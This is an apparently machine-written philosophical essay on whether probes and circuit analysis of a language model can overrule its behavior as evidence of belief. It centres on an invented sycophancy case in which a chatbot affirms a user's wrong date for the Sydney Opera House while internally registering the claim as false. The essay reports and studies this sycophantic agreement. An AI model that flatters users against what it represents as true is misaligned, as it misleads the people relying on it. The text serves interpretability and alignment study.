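# Can evidence from inside an AI system overrule what its behavior says it believes?

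## What counts as behavioral and internal evidence of belief

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. There are two kinds of evidence about what such a model believes, if it believes anything, and they can conflict. Behavioral evidence is what the model says and does, and what it would say and do, across prompts and situations. Internal evidence is findings about the numbers and mechanisms inside the network, which researchers can read and alter while it runs.

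Suppose a user tells a chatbot they are sure the Sydney Opera House opened before 1970 and asks it to confirm this. The chatbot says that it did, although it opened in 1973. During the exchange, a researcher is running a probe, a small separate classifier she has trained to predict from the model's internal numbers whether a statement is true. The probe classifies "The Sydney Opera House opened before 1970" as false. What does the chatbot believe?

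The case is invented, but the behavior in it is common and is called sycophancy. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, distinguishes two explanations of it. Either the model does not distinguish the user's false claim from a true one, or it registers the error and something later in the computation produces agreement anyway. The probe's reading seems to support the second explanation, but it doesn't settle what the chatbot believes, because an error signal inside a network need not be a belief.

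The reply is also only a small part of the behavioral evidence. The researcher could open a fresh conversation and ask, with no hint, when the Opera House opened. She could ask for a timeline of famous buildings, or have another user suggest 1985 and see whether the chatbot agrees with that too. If it gives 1973 when nobody suggests a date but repeats any date a user suggests, she has reason to distrust the original reply without looking inside the chatbot.

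Researchers disagree about how much a language model's behavior can reveal about its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that the usual ways of eliciting a person's honest opinion fail for language models. One can offer a person a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true and see which bet they take, but a language model cannot collect the dollar and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behavior was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. This second point is now dated, because models work as agents that write code and use web browsers over many steps. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat this behavior as a much richer record for an interpreter to work from.

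### Belief, stored and active

Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance toward a proposition. A proposition is, roughly, what a sentence expresses, the thing that is true or false. A person can take different attitudes toward the same proposition, such as believing that it will rain, hoping so, or supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the difference matters greatly in an AI system, since a system that believes a war has broken out may not have a war as its goal. In the Opera House example, the chatbot has to represent the user's claim somehow in order to answer it, so finding the claim represented inside the model does not show that the model believes it.

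People hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. This is a stored, or "dispositional", belief. It becomes active, or "occurrent", when the person wakes and answers a question about France's capital. Chalmers maps this distinction onto neural networks in the same way as Goldstein and Levinstein. Stored beliefs, if a model has any, would be in its weights, the numbers that are set by training and normally stay fixed during a conversation. Active beliefs would be in its activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer while processing an input.

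So a probe that reads activations can find at most an active belief, at one point in one computation. The chatbot's answers in other conversations are more relevant to its stored beliefs. The stored and active beliefs could differ. Perhaps the weights reliably yield 1973, but this user's message changes the model's judgment in this conversation. The chatbot would then have briefly changed its mind, and its reply would be sincere. The probe's reading is evidence against this explanation because it comes from the same conversation in which the chatbot agreed.

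Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs that the best overall interpretation assigns to it. An interpreter assigns beliefs and desires together to make sense of what the system does, and follows a principle of charity, which means treating the system's beliefs as largely true and reasonable, other things equal. The combination matters because a single reply fits more than one. The chatbot may believe the earlier date and aim to be accurate, or it may believe the later date and aim to please. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the second possibility about language models in general, suggesting that a steady goal of pleasing the user could explain why the models' answers change a good deal with the wording of a prompt. Interpretationists differ over what evidence the interpreter may use. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett worked from behavior, while David Lewis allowed every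 physical fact about the subject.

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the causal role of belief. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske are its best-known defenders. On this view, the chatbot believes that the Opera House opened after 1970 only if it has an internal state that represents this, feeds into its inferences and helps steer what it writes. A representationalist will therefore want to know more about the probe than its output for one sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for the state the probe reads: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

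### From text to activations to output

A language model takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Given the prompt "The Sydney Opera House opened in", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for each token. At this stage "House" has the same vector as it would in a text about mortgages.

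The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "House" can reflect that this house is an opera house in Sydney. A small neural network then processes each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector, which goes on to the next layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads.

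After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final token, here "in", to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. Researchers often measure that final vector because anything that influences the next token must reach it.

Training sets a model's weights, but no stage of it directly optimizes for true beliefs. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it toward responses that people rate highly, which, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, also makes it better at telling users what they want to hear. They add that a system can track truth as a means to some other end, as humans do at least some of the time even though evolution selected them for reproduction.

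### Reading activations with a probe

To see how a probe works, imagine a model whose activations at some layer are just two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Herrmann and Levinstein use a toy of this kind, though the figures below are made up for illustration. The researcher feeds in six statements whose truth she knows and records the two numbers at the last token of each. She then fits a linear classifier:

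$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + b)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probe's probability that the statement is true, and training finds the numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$. Training starts from arbitrary values for these numbers and computes $p$ for each statement. The penalty for a statement is $-\log p$ if it is true and $-\log(1-p)$ if it is false. Training then adjusts the three numbers slightly to reduce the total penalty, and repeats the process. Suppose it stops at $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 1$ and $b = -4.5$. The score in the table is then $2a_1 + a_2 - 4.5$.

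| Statement | Label | Activations | Score | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon is in France | true | (3, 1) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Nine is larger than four | true | (2, 3) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Owls are birds | true | (4, 2) | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| Lisbon is in Norway | false | (1, 0) | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Three is larger than eight | false | (0, 2) | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Trout are mammals | false | (−1, 1) | −5.5 | 0.004 |
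| The Sydney Opera House opened before 1970 | not used in training | (1, 1) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

On a graph, the true statements lie on one side of the line $2a_1 + a_2 = 4.5$ and the false ones on the other. The arrow (2, 1), which is perpendicular to that line, is the truth direction. The further along it an activation lies, the higher the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. The probe receives only the two numbers, not the sentence, and it places the Opera House statement on the false side.

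There is a quicker way to get a direction, which is to subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other. Pandey does this with 200 pairs of prompts per task:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

where $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two members of pair $i$. In the toy case the averages are (3, 2) and (0, 1), so $d$ is (3, 1), close to the trained direction though not identical.

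What a probe detects depends on its labels. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trains the same sort of classifier on labels for whether the model is being sycophantic, and gets a detector of sycophancy. Even with the right labels, high accuracy on new statements shows only that the answer can be worked out from information in the activations. The model itself may never use that information. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the worry with Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes recovered the state of the board from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. But if the activations merely recorded the moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and compute the board from those moves, even though the model itself had no representation of the board.

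### Interventions and circuits

An intervention tests whether the model uses what the probe reads. The researcher changes the internal state and watches the output. In the toy case, she could add (2, 1) to the Opera House activation, which moves it from (1, 1) to (3, 2) and the probe's probability from 0.18 to 0.97, and then let the model continue its computation. If the model's answer to a neutral true-or-false question about the date changes from "false" to "true", the model was relying on that state. If the answer stays the same, the probe has probably found information the model contains but doesn't use. Othello-GPT passed this kind of test. When researchers edited its activations to flip a square, its moves changed to suit the altered board.

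A belief should also affect more than a model's answers to true-or-false questions. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and it then recommends the newspaper, the edited state had some of the effects expected of a belief.

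Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a related use of interventions to trace errors. Suppose a model gives a wrong output and a probe shows a matching wrong value inside the model. If correcting that value also corrects the output, the internal error probably caused the wrong output. The Opera House case differs because the probe's reading is already right but the reply is still wrong, so the error must arise elsewhere.

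Finding out where is a job for circuit analysis. A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together carry out a step of a model's computation, and tracing one means intervening on many components to see which pass what to which. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, did this for cases much like the Opera House one. They collected four-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly when asked plainly and wrongly once the user had named a wrong option. Then they copied the activations at the last token from the plain run into the run with the user's opinion, one layer at a time, and measured how far the right answer came back:

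$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{opinion}}}{D_{\text{plain}} - D_{\text{opinion}}}$$

$D$ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the user's answer. A recovery of 0 means the copying made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference.

Recovery began to rise around layer 12, but the answer only became readable in the activations after layer 16, so the user's opinion was present before the model retrieved an answer. In control prompts, which contained no opinion but had the letters of two options swapped, recovery jumped only at layer 17. A small group of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Switching these heads off removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely changed accuracy on plain questions. In the two other models studied, the opinion was spread over more heads.

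A probe alone could not have revealed that order of events. But the study also complicates the Opera House story. Chen and colleagues put probes on the later heads, which retrieve the answer, and the probes read the correct option in the plain run and the user's wrong option in the other. Internal evidence from those heads would match the chatbot's reply. Pandey compared how heads respond to users' false opinions and to their true ones, and found in twelve open models that heads which separate true from false statements still carry an error signal under pressure to agree. The results are compatible, since they concern different measurements and one network can hold both signals. But they make it risky to treat a reading from one part of a model as the model's internal verdict on a statement.

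### What it would mean to overrule the reply

Probes, interventions and circuit analysis provide facts about a network. What those facts show about belief depends on what belief is, and internal evidence could play any of three roles.

Internal evidence could be a clue to what the system would do. Someone who thinks that behavior settles belief can still use a probe, much as one can check a thermostat's setting to learn when the heating will come on without waiting for a cold night. If the state that the probe detects drives the chatbot's answers in neutral conversations, the researcher can predict that the chatbot will put the Opera House in the right place on a timeline. The probe then overrules the chatbot's reply because the reply is one piece of behavior, and the probe predicts a lot of other behavior that outweighs it. If that prediction fails, and the chatbot goes on dating the building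 before 1970 under every prompt and in every task, then on this view it believes the earlier date and the probe's result was misleading.

Internal evidence could instead be part of what a good interpretation must fit. Two systems might give the same replies to every possible prompt but compute them differently, and an interpreter who considers that difference may assign them different beliefs. An internal finding would then overrule the belief that behavior suggests by changing which interpretation is best. For example, "it believes the earlier date and aims at accuracy" might fit every reply on record. But if circuit analysis found a path from the user's opinion to the reply that bypassed the state the probe reads, "it believes the later date and aims to please" might be the better interpretation. The finding is still one consideration among several, and the interpreter could reject it if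 accepting it made everything else the chatbot does much harder to explain.

For a representationalist, a belief is an internal state, so internal evidence can be evidence of the belief itself, while the reply is either an effect of that state or a failure to express it. Internal evidence can then correct the reply, as a blood test can correct a patient's report of feeling well. If the chatbot has a state that represents the later date and functions as a belief, it believes the later date, whatever it told the user. But a probe may not show that the chatbot has such a state. It may be detecting a property that merely accompanies truth in the statements it was trained on, such as being widely accepted. And a state that the model never uses is not a belief on this view, however accurately a probe can detect it.

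## The view that behavior settles what a system believes

People ascribed beliefs to one another long before anyone knew what the brain did. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, but he could presumably tell what his students believed. According to the behavioral form of interpretationism, no later discovery about brains could have shown that such ascriptions were wrong, provided they made good sense of what people said and did. Likewise, on this view, no discovery about a language model's activations could show that an ascription of belief to the model was wrong, provided it made good sense of the model's behavior.

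In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish a stronger and a weaker version of the view, following the philosopher William Child. On the stronger, constitutive version, believing something consists in being suitably interpretable as believing it. On the weaker, non-constitutive version, believing something and being suitably interpretable as believing it always go together, but the first need not consist in the second. Neither version requires a believer to have any particular internal structure.

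### Davidson's radical interpreter

Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter among speakers of a language unknown to her, without a dictionary or a bilingual guide. According to Gross in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, her evidence is which sentences a speaker holds true in which circumstances.

A speaker accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what he believes, and an interpreter starts out knowing neither. Suppose a man says yes to a certain sentence whenever it rains and no whenever it is dry. The sentence might mean that it is raining, in which case he is right about the weather, or that it is dry, in which case he is always wrong. Both readings fit everything he has said. The principle of charity lets the interpreter reject the second, and once she has settled the meaning she can also recognize his mistakes. If he later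 says yes on a dry afternoon while a neighbor's sprinkler is hitting his roof, she can conclude that he falsely believes it is raining.

Davidson held that interpreting a speaker requires charity, which means assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. An interpreter who finds a speaker wrong about nearly everything no longer has reason to think that his sentences are about rain or roofs. Davidson concluded that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. Children learn their first language from the same kind of evidence that an interpreter uses, so what people mean by their words cannot depend on anything that this evidence never reveals.

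A language model's circumstances are mostly text, so its interpreter would record which statements it accepts after which prompts. If the Opera House chatbot gets most dates right when people ask plainly, then under the principle of charity she takes its words to have their usual meaning. She then treats its agreement with the confident user as an exception to explain, perhaps as a mistake or a wish to please.

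### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Daniel Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behavior people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who predicts in this way takes the intentional stance. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from a thing's material makeup and the laws of physics, and someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will work as designed. It is easy to predict from the intentional stance that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at them. To predict this from the physical stance, one would have to trace the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from there to the muscles.

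Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that beliefs are more than a useful fiction for predicting behavior. His example is a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer, even if some dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, so nine exceptions add only about 90 bits. If someone flips half the dots at random, the rule no longer shortens the description and the pattern is gone. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. Beliefs are real in this sense because ascribing them gives a much shorter description of what people do than physics could, though with some errors.

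He then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single rule about how many of their neighbors are on. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. Because nothing in the grid is hidden, an observer could know the state of every cell and predict the next state with certainty. But working out the next chess move this way would mean calculating the states of trillions of cells over many thousands of steps. An observer who realized that the cells were playing chess could often work out the likely move in her head.

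Researchers who hold a language model's weights are in a similar position, since they can read every number in the model. On Dennett's view, those numbers correspond to the list of dots. They contain all the data, but what the model believes depends on which patterns are in the data.

### Why a look inside could not veto a good interpretation

Jerry Fodor accepted that belief ascriptions predict behavior well, but thought that the pattern must also exist, in a cleaner form, as structures in the brain. Dennett replied that a clean pattern need not have a clean source. He had made his first pictures of five black bars by printing exact bars and adding noise. For a second set, he scattered dots thickly around five positions, which gave blurred bands. He then repeatedly picked a small window at random and turned all the dots in it to the majority color, and sharp bars gradually emerged. A careful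 observer could tell the two kinds of picture apart, but "five black bars" is a good description of both.

Dennett suggests that because words are discrete, a sentence makes the belief it expresses look more definite than it is. If he is right, researchers might find no separate item in a brain or a network that means "the Opera House opened in 1973", even though the system believes it.

A representationalist will object that beliefs cause actions, and that only an internal state can cause an action. Dennett answers with the example of a restaurant that puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing its color. Dennett counts a difference that reliably changes what happens next as a cause, and here the difference is in what people come to believe.

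Different mechanisms can also produce the same pattern of behavior. For example, sycophantic agreement involved fewer attention heads in one of Chen and colleagues' models than in the others. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the point by imagining that an advanced alien species contacts humanity. People could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether their internal structure could produce consciousness.

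These arguments are not equally strong. The fact that people managed without neuroscience shows that behavior can reveal what someone believes, but not that internal evidence could never correct that judgment. Doctors recognized influenza long before anyone had seen the virus, and a test for the virus can now overrule their diagnosis. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes a realist who thinks of belief this way, as an internal fact that observers can often guess reliably. The interpretationist instead compares having a belief to having style or talent, and nobody expects a scan to show that someone whose every outfit is stylish has no style.

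So the case against letting internal evidence overrule behavior depends on belief being more like style than like a virus, and the picture of the bars shows only that this could be so. An interpretationist can also let internal evidence count, as Lewis did. Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up each reply in a giant table, and many philosophers deny that such a machine would think, however well it talked.

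Dennett also concedes that physical predictions beat intentional ones whenever someone can make both and the two conflict. Internal evidence could therefore show that a chatbot is about to give an answer its interpreter did not expect. Her prediction would then be wrong, but she could treat the answer as noise and keep her interpretation if it goes on predicting well.

### Interpreting language models

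In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to a language model's ability to refer to someone by a name it has just made up. The opposing view is that a model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and believes nothing. Lederman and Mahowald grant that even a new sentence from a model could inherit its meaning from human text. But they also asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction.

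The description fits Robespierre. Presumably no human author had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name could not have inherited its reference from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the smoothest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts how the model would answer further questions about Starlight. One could instead attribute the reference to the user's intention in writing the prompt, but Lederman and Mahowald think the name would refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the prompt.

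They also require a good explanation to be sufficiently simpler than its rivals and to predict accurately enough across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because gravity is just as simple and predicts more. An explanation from someone's cell biology might predict that they will buy a coffee, but it would be vastly more complicated than "they want coffee", without enough extra accuracy to make up for it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should become somewhat more confident that language models have beliefs and intentions.

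In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend a bolder conclusion while staying neutral on what belief consists in. They start from simple observations, for example that ChatGPT understands the question "What is the capital of France?" and answers it correctly. They argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows something believes it. They treat these steps as reasonable defaults, like a teacher's inference from exam answers to what a student knows.

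They consider the objection that ChatGPT lacks internal representations and so cannot really reason. Their example is a race between four people in which exactly two tie. Claude correctly answers that there are 36 possible results, since there are 6 ways to choose the pair who tie and 6 ways to order that pair and the other two people. A skeptic can reply that the model contains only linear algebra, and nothing in it looks like counting pairs.

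Cappelen and Dever respond that a thinker can follow a rule without applying it internally at the time. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains a grammar module that she rarely uses while talking. She mostly uses quick shortcuts to adapt sentences she remembers, and the module occasionally checks and corrects those shortcuts. A scan taken while she talks would show only the shortcuts, but she is still following the rules of grammar because they shaped her habits. The module could even be outside her head, in a linguist who corrects her or in the practice of her community. So a researcher who finds no reasoning step inside a model may be looking in the wrong place.

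They also deny that finding a suggestive internal state is enough to show what a system represents. If a neuron responds most strongly to images that resemble a dog's snout, the label "snout" comes from the researchers. If thinking about Aristotle activated neurons in the shape of Argentina, nobody would conclude that the thinker was representing Argentina.

This second argument is weaker against interventions than against labeled images. The edits to Othello-GPT, for example, showed what its internal board did as well as what it resembled. The first argument is also limited, because Cappelen and Dever accept that a system might give a right answer from memory, without reasoning, and that contrary evidence can defeat their default inference. If researchers traced Claude's "36" to a copy of the same puzzle in its training data, that would be contrary evidence, and some of it would be internal.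 Their reply works best against someone who looks for a representation, fails to find one, and concludes that the system isn't reasoning.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define a system as having particular beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), Smolin and Wilder quote this definition and measure how well such predictions work.

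In the study, nine models received 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

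Each case has 16 separate prompts about the same unknown. One asks for a numerical probability, and two ask for a choice among five levels of likelihood. The other thirteen ask for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of those also specify when to say yes, by giving a probability threshold, a bet, or how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. A bet that wins $r$ points if the patient is ill and otherwise loses one point is worth taking when $zr > 1 - z$, or equivalently $z > 1/(r+1)$, where $z$ is the probability of illness. A bet that wins nine points and a prompt in which a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm therefore both call for the same decisions as an instruction to screen above 10%.

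Smolin and Wilder suppose that one hidden number, $z_i$, lies behind all of a model's answers to case $i$. They read it as the model's degree of belief:

$$z_i \text{ is drawn from } P, \qquad a_{ij} \text{ is drawn from } F_j(z_i)$$

$P$ describes how these numbers are spread across cases. The answer to prompt $j$ is $a_{ij}$, and $F_j$ gives the chance of each possible answer for a given $z_i$. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is

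$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_{ij}=\text{yes})}{\Pr(a_{ij}=\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z_i}{1-z_i}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

and for the numerical probability it is

$$a_{i,\text{prob}} \sim \text{Beta}\big(z_i\phi,\ (1-z_i)\phi\big)$$

which is a distribution with average $z_i$ that gets narrower as $\phi$ grows.

With the invented values $\alpha_j = 2.2$ and $\beta_j = 1$, the model is equally likely to answer yes or no when $z_i$ is about 10%. It answers yes 79% of the time when $z_i$ is 30%, and 32% of the time when $z_i$ is 5%. If $\alpha_j$ is 6.6 and $\beta_j$ is 3, the model is still evenly split at about 10%, but it answers yes 98% of the time at 30% and 10% of the time at 5%. A high $\beta_j$ thus describes a model that acts on a firm threshold, and a $\beta_j$ near zero describes one whose decisions depend little on $z_i$.

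A single number could in principle encode any behavior, with its first decimal digit fixing the answer to the first prompt, its second digit the answer to the second, and so on. Smolin and Wilder prevent this by requiring a positive $\beta_j$, so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. They also treat the answers as independent once $z_i$ is fixed, so $z_i$ has to account for everything the answers have in common. The rule for the numerical report ties $z_i$ to the probability scale.

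Finally, the number has to predict answers that weren't used to infer it. Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations on one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred $z_i$ from the three likelihood judgments and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred $z_i$ from the decisions and predicted the judgments.

For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The scores were much lower for weaker models and broadly rose with general capability. Giving each case a second hidden number barely improved the predictions.

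Smolin and Wilder also fitted the equations without one way of posing the decision, or without a whole domain, and then tested them on what they had left out. The equations still explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation for the most capable models, but their predictions for weaker models became considerably less accurate.

This is good evidence that belief ascriptions compress the behavior of strong models, as Dennett's test requires. But it covers only one-off judgments about yes-or-no questions, and Smolin and Wilder point out that a skeptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. *Fictionalism about Personas* offers such a skeptic an explanation: the beliefs that predict behavior so well belong to a fictional character that the model generates.

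### Answers that shift with the wording

A common objection to interpreting language models is that their answers depend too much on the wording of the question. If a model gives an event a 60% probability and then turns down a bet on it at two to one, it may seem to have no settled belief about the event.

Smolin and Wilder separate a model's degree of belief, $z$, from how it turns that belief into an answer. Each prompt has its own $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, so they can compute the value of $z$ at which a model switches from no to yes and compare it with the value the prompt implies. Weaker models often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction, as a person who dislikes gambling might. But the same $z$ helped predict both answers. These framing effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared this way.

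So wording can change an answer without changing the belief behind it, as long as the changes are regular. Erratic changes would lower $\beta_j$ and make the predictions inaccurate, which is roughly what happened with the weakest models. The objection therefore applies strongly to those models and much less to recent ones. The study may somewhat understate the problem, because it kept only cases in which a program could read all 16 answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, this removed 37% of the Werewolf cases. The prompts also vary the task and the stakes, but none includes a user who insists on an answer.

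### The Opera House reply

A behavioral interpreter could extend the method to the sycophantic chatbot. She would use neutral questions to infer how strongly it believes each of many claims, then have a confident user assert the same claims and record how often it agrees. If it agrees often, but less often when it is surer that the user is wrong, then pressure has lowered its threshold for saying yes. She could conclude that it believes the Opera House opened after 1970 even though it agrees with the user. If it agrees with everything the user asserts, $\beta_j$ is zero for such prompts, and its reply to the user is no evidence of what it believes.

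Either way, she still has to consider whether the user changed the model's mind. Smolin and Wilder studied a related change, in which a model's beliefs shift as it reasons. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five separate times about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number, and then collected five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation among the estimates for a case depended on which reasoning came before. Estimates generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning, but they usually had some predictive value even when they followed different reasoning. A model can thus have a fairly stable tendency to judge a case one way and still reach different beliefs in different conversations.

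The interpreter can branch the Opera House conversation in the same way, using copies that end just after the chatbot's reply. She asks one copy for a timeline for a museum that will check every date, asks another whether a tourist could have attended a concert at the Opera House in 1968, and offers a third a bet on the opening year. If the copies still treat 1973 as the date, the chatbot never believed what it told the user. If they all treat the building as open by 1968, even when agreement would please nobody, then in this conversation the chatbot believes the earlier date. The probe would still classify the user's claim as false, but on this view that result is only a reason to ask more questions.

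## The view that the best interpretation uses every physical fact

In David Lewis's version of interpretationism, the best interpretation has to fit every physical fact about the subject. Those facts include the state of each neuron in a person, and they would include each weight and activation in a chatbot. The interpreter can therefore use a finding like the probe's directly.

### Solving for Karl

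In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. Chalmers quotes the problem: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." The rest is what Karl believes and desires, and what his sentences mean. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) that P can include Karl's body, surroundings, ancestry and possible futures, as long as the description uses no mental terms. The interpreter may know that Karl's throat made a certain sound, but she has to work out that he was complaining.

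Many combinations of beliefs, desires and meanings would fit the same facts, so Lewis adds principles that an interpretation should satisfy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains six of them, and the last column of the table applies them to the Opera House chatbot.

| Principle | What the interpreter should assume | The chatbot |
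|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to | It probably has the right date, which must have been common in its training text |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | Its beliefs and desires make "yes, before 1970" a sensible reply |
| Truthfulness | He is willing to assert only what he thinks very probably true | It believes what it told the user |
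| Generativity | The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite set of simple, uniform rules | "Opened" means the same here as in its other conversations |
| Manifestation | His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say | If it believes the later date, it will give that date in some conversations |
| Triangle | His attitudes come out the same in his language and in the interpreter's | Describing its belief in German or English makes no difference to what it believes |

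An interpreter can follow the principle of charity and still attribute false beliefs to Karl. Lewis suggests that Karl and his interpreter should learn from evidence in the same way, so that she would have ended up with roughly his beliefs if she had lived his life. Someone who grew up with a misprinted almanac can be wrong about the Opera House without being unreasonable.

Charity and truthfulness conflict in the chatbot's case, because an interpreter can treat its reply as sincere only by assuming it has the date wrong. Where no solution satisfies every principle, Lewis looks for the best compromise.

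Davidson's interpreter had only behavior as evidence and had to work out beliefs and meanings together. In Lewis's view, Davidson relied on charity, generativity and the triangle principle and neglected Lewis's other three principles. Lewis's interpreter first uses charity and rationalization to work out Karl's beliefs and desires. She then uses truthfulness to infer what his sentences mean from what he believes.

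The difference in evidence was at first smaller than it sounds. Elliott points out that the 1974 method uses P for only two things, Karl's behavior and the evidence that has reached his senses. The interpreter may look inside Karl's skull, but the method doesn't use what she finds there. Lewis later called the paper "too behaviouristic".

### Beliefs as states inside Karl

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) now has the interpreter assign beliefs and desires to physical states, based on what those states do across Karl's whole kind. Lewis compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in 58Cs generally. If a defect in one 58C changed the state's effects, someone who studied only that calculator would have no reason to connect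 the state with the number. Lewis holds that the defective calculator, when in that state, still has the number in register 17. Likewise, Karl might believe he is a fool even though nothing he does suggests that he believes it, because he is in the state that amounts to this belief in people generally.

This version lets internal evidence overrule behavior. Suppose researchers find a state that usually leads a chatbot to treat a statement as false, so that it denies the statement and turns down bets on it. Suppose the chatbot is in this state about a date the user gave, yet agrees with the user. On Lewis's later view, it disbelieves the date even if the state has none of its usual effects in this conversation. But such exceptions must be uncommon, because a state that rarely affected what the chatbot did would not be disbelief.

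The verdict also depends on the kind the chatbot belongs to, which could be one model, a family of models or language models in general. Lewis admits that nothing may settle such a choice, and that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the options disagree. He also allows that human hardware might vary so much that Karl's kind contains only Karl and his possible counterparts. Language models may vary that much too, since Chen and colleagues' models produced sycophantic agreement in such different ways.

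To say what a state's content is, Lewis uses a simplified model of an agent, which Elliott sets out. For each way the world could be, $w$, the agent has a probability $C(w)$ and a value $U(w)$. After evidence $e$, the value of an action $b$ is

$$V(b) = \sum_w C(w \mid e, b)\,U(w)$$

This is the average value of the worlds in which the agent does $b$, weighted by their probability. A pair of $C$ and $U$ fits the agent's state if the agent would do the action with the highest $V$, whatever evidence it received.

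Suppose the chatbot's $C$ gives a probability of 0.9 to the Opera House having opened before 1970, and its $U$ is 1 for a true reply and 0 for a false one. Then "yes" is worth 0.9 and "no" is worth 0.1. Suppose instead that $C$ gives the early opening a probability of 0.05, and $U$ is 1 if the user likes the reply and 0 otherwise. If the user plainly wants a "yes", then "yes" is worth 1 and "no" is worth 0. Both pairs of $C$ and $U$ fit the reply "yes", but they predict different replies if the user would be annoyed by a wrong date. The best reply is then still "yes" on the first pair, but "no" on the second, where it is worth 0.95.

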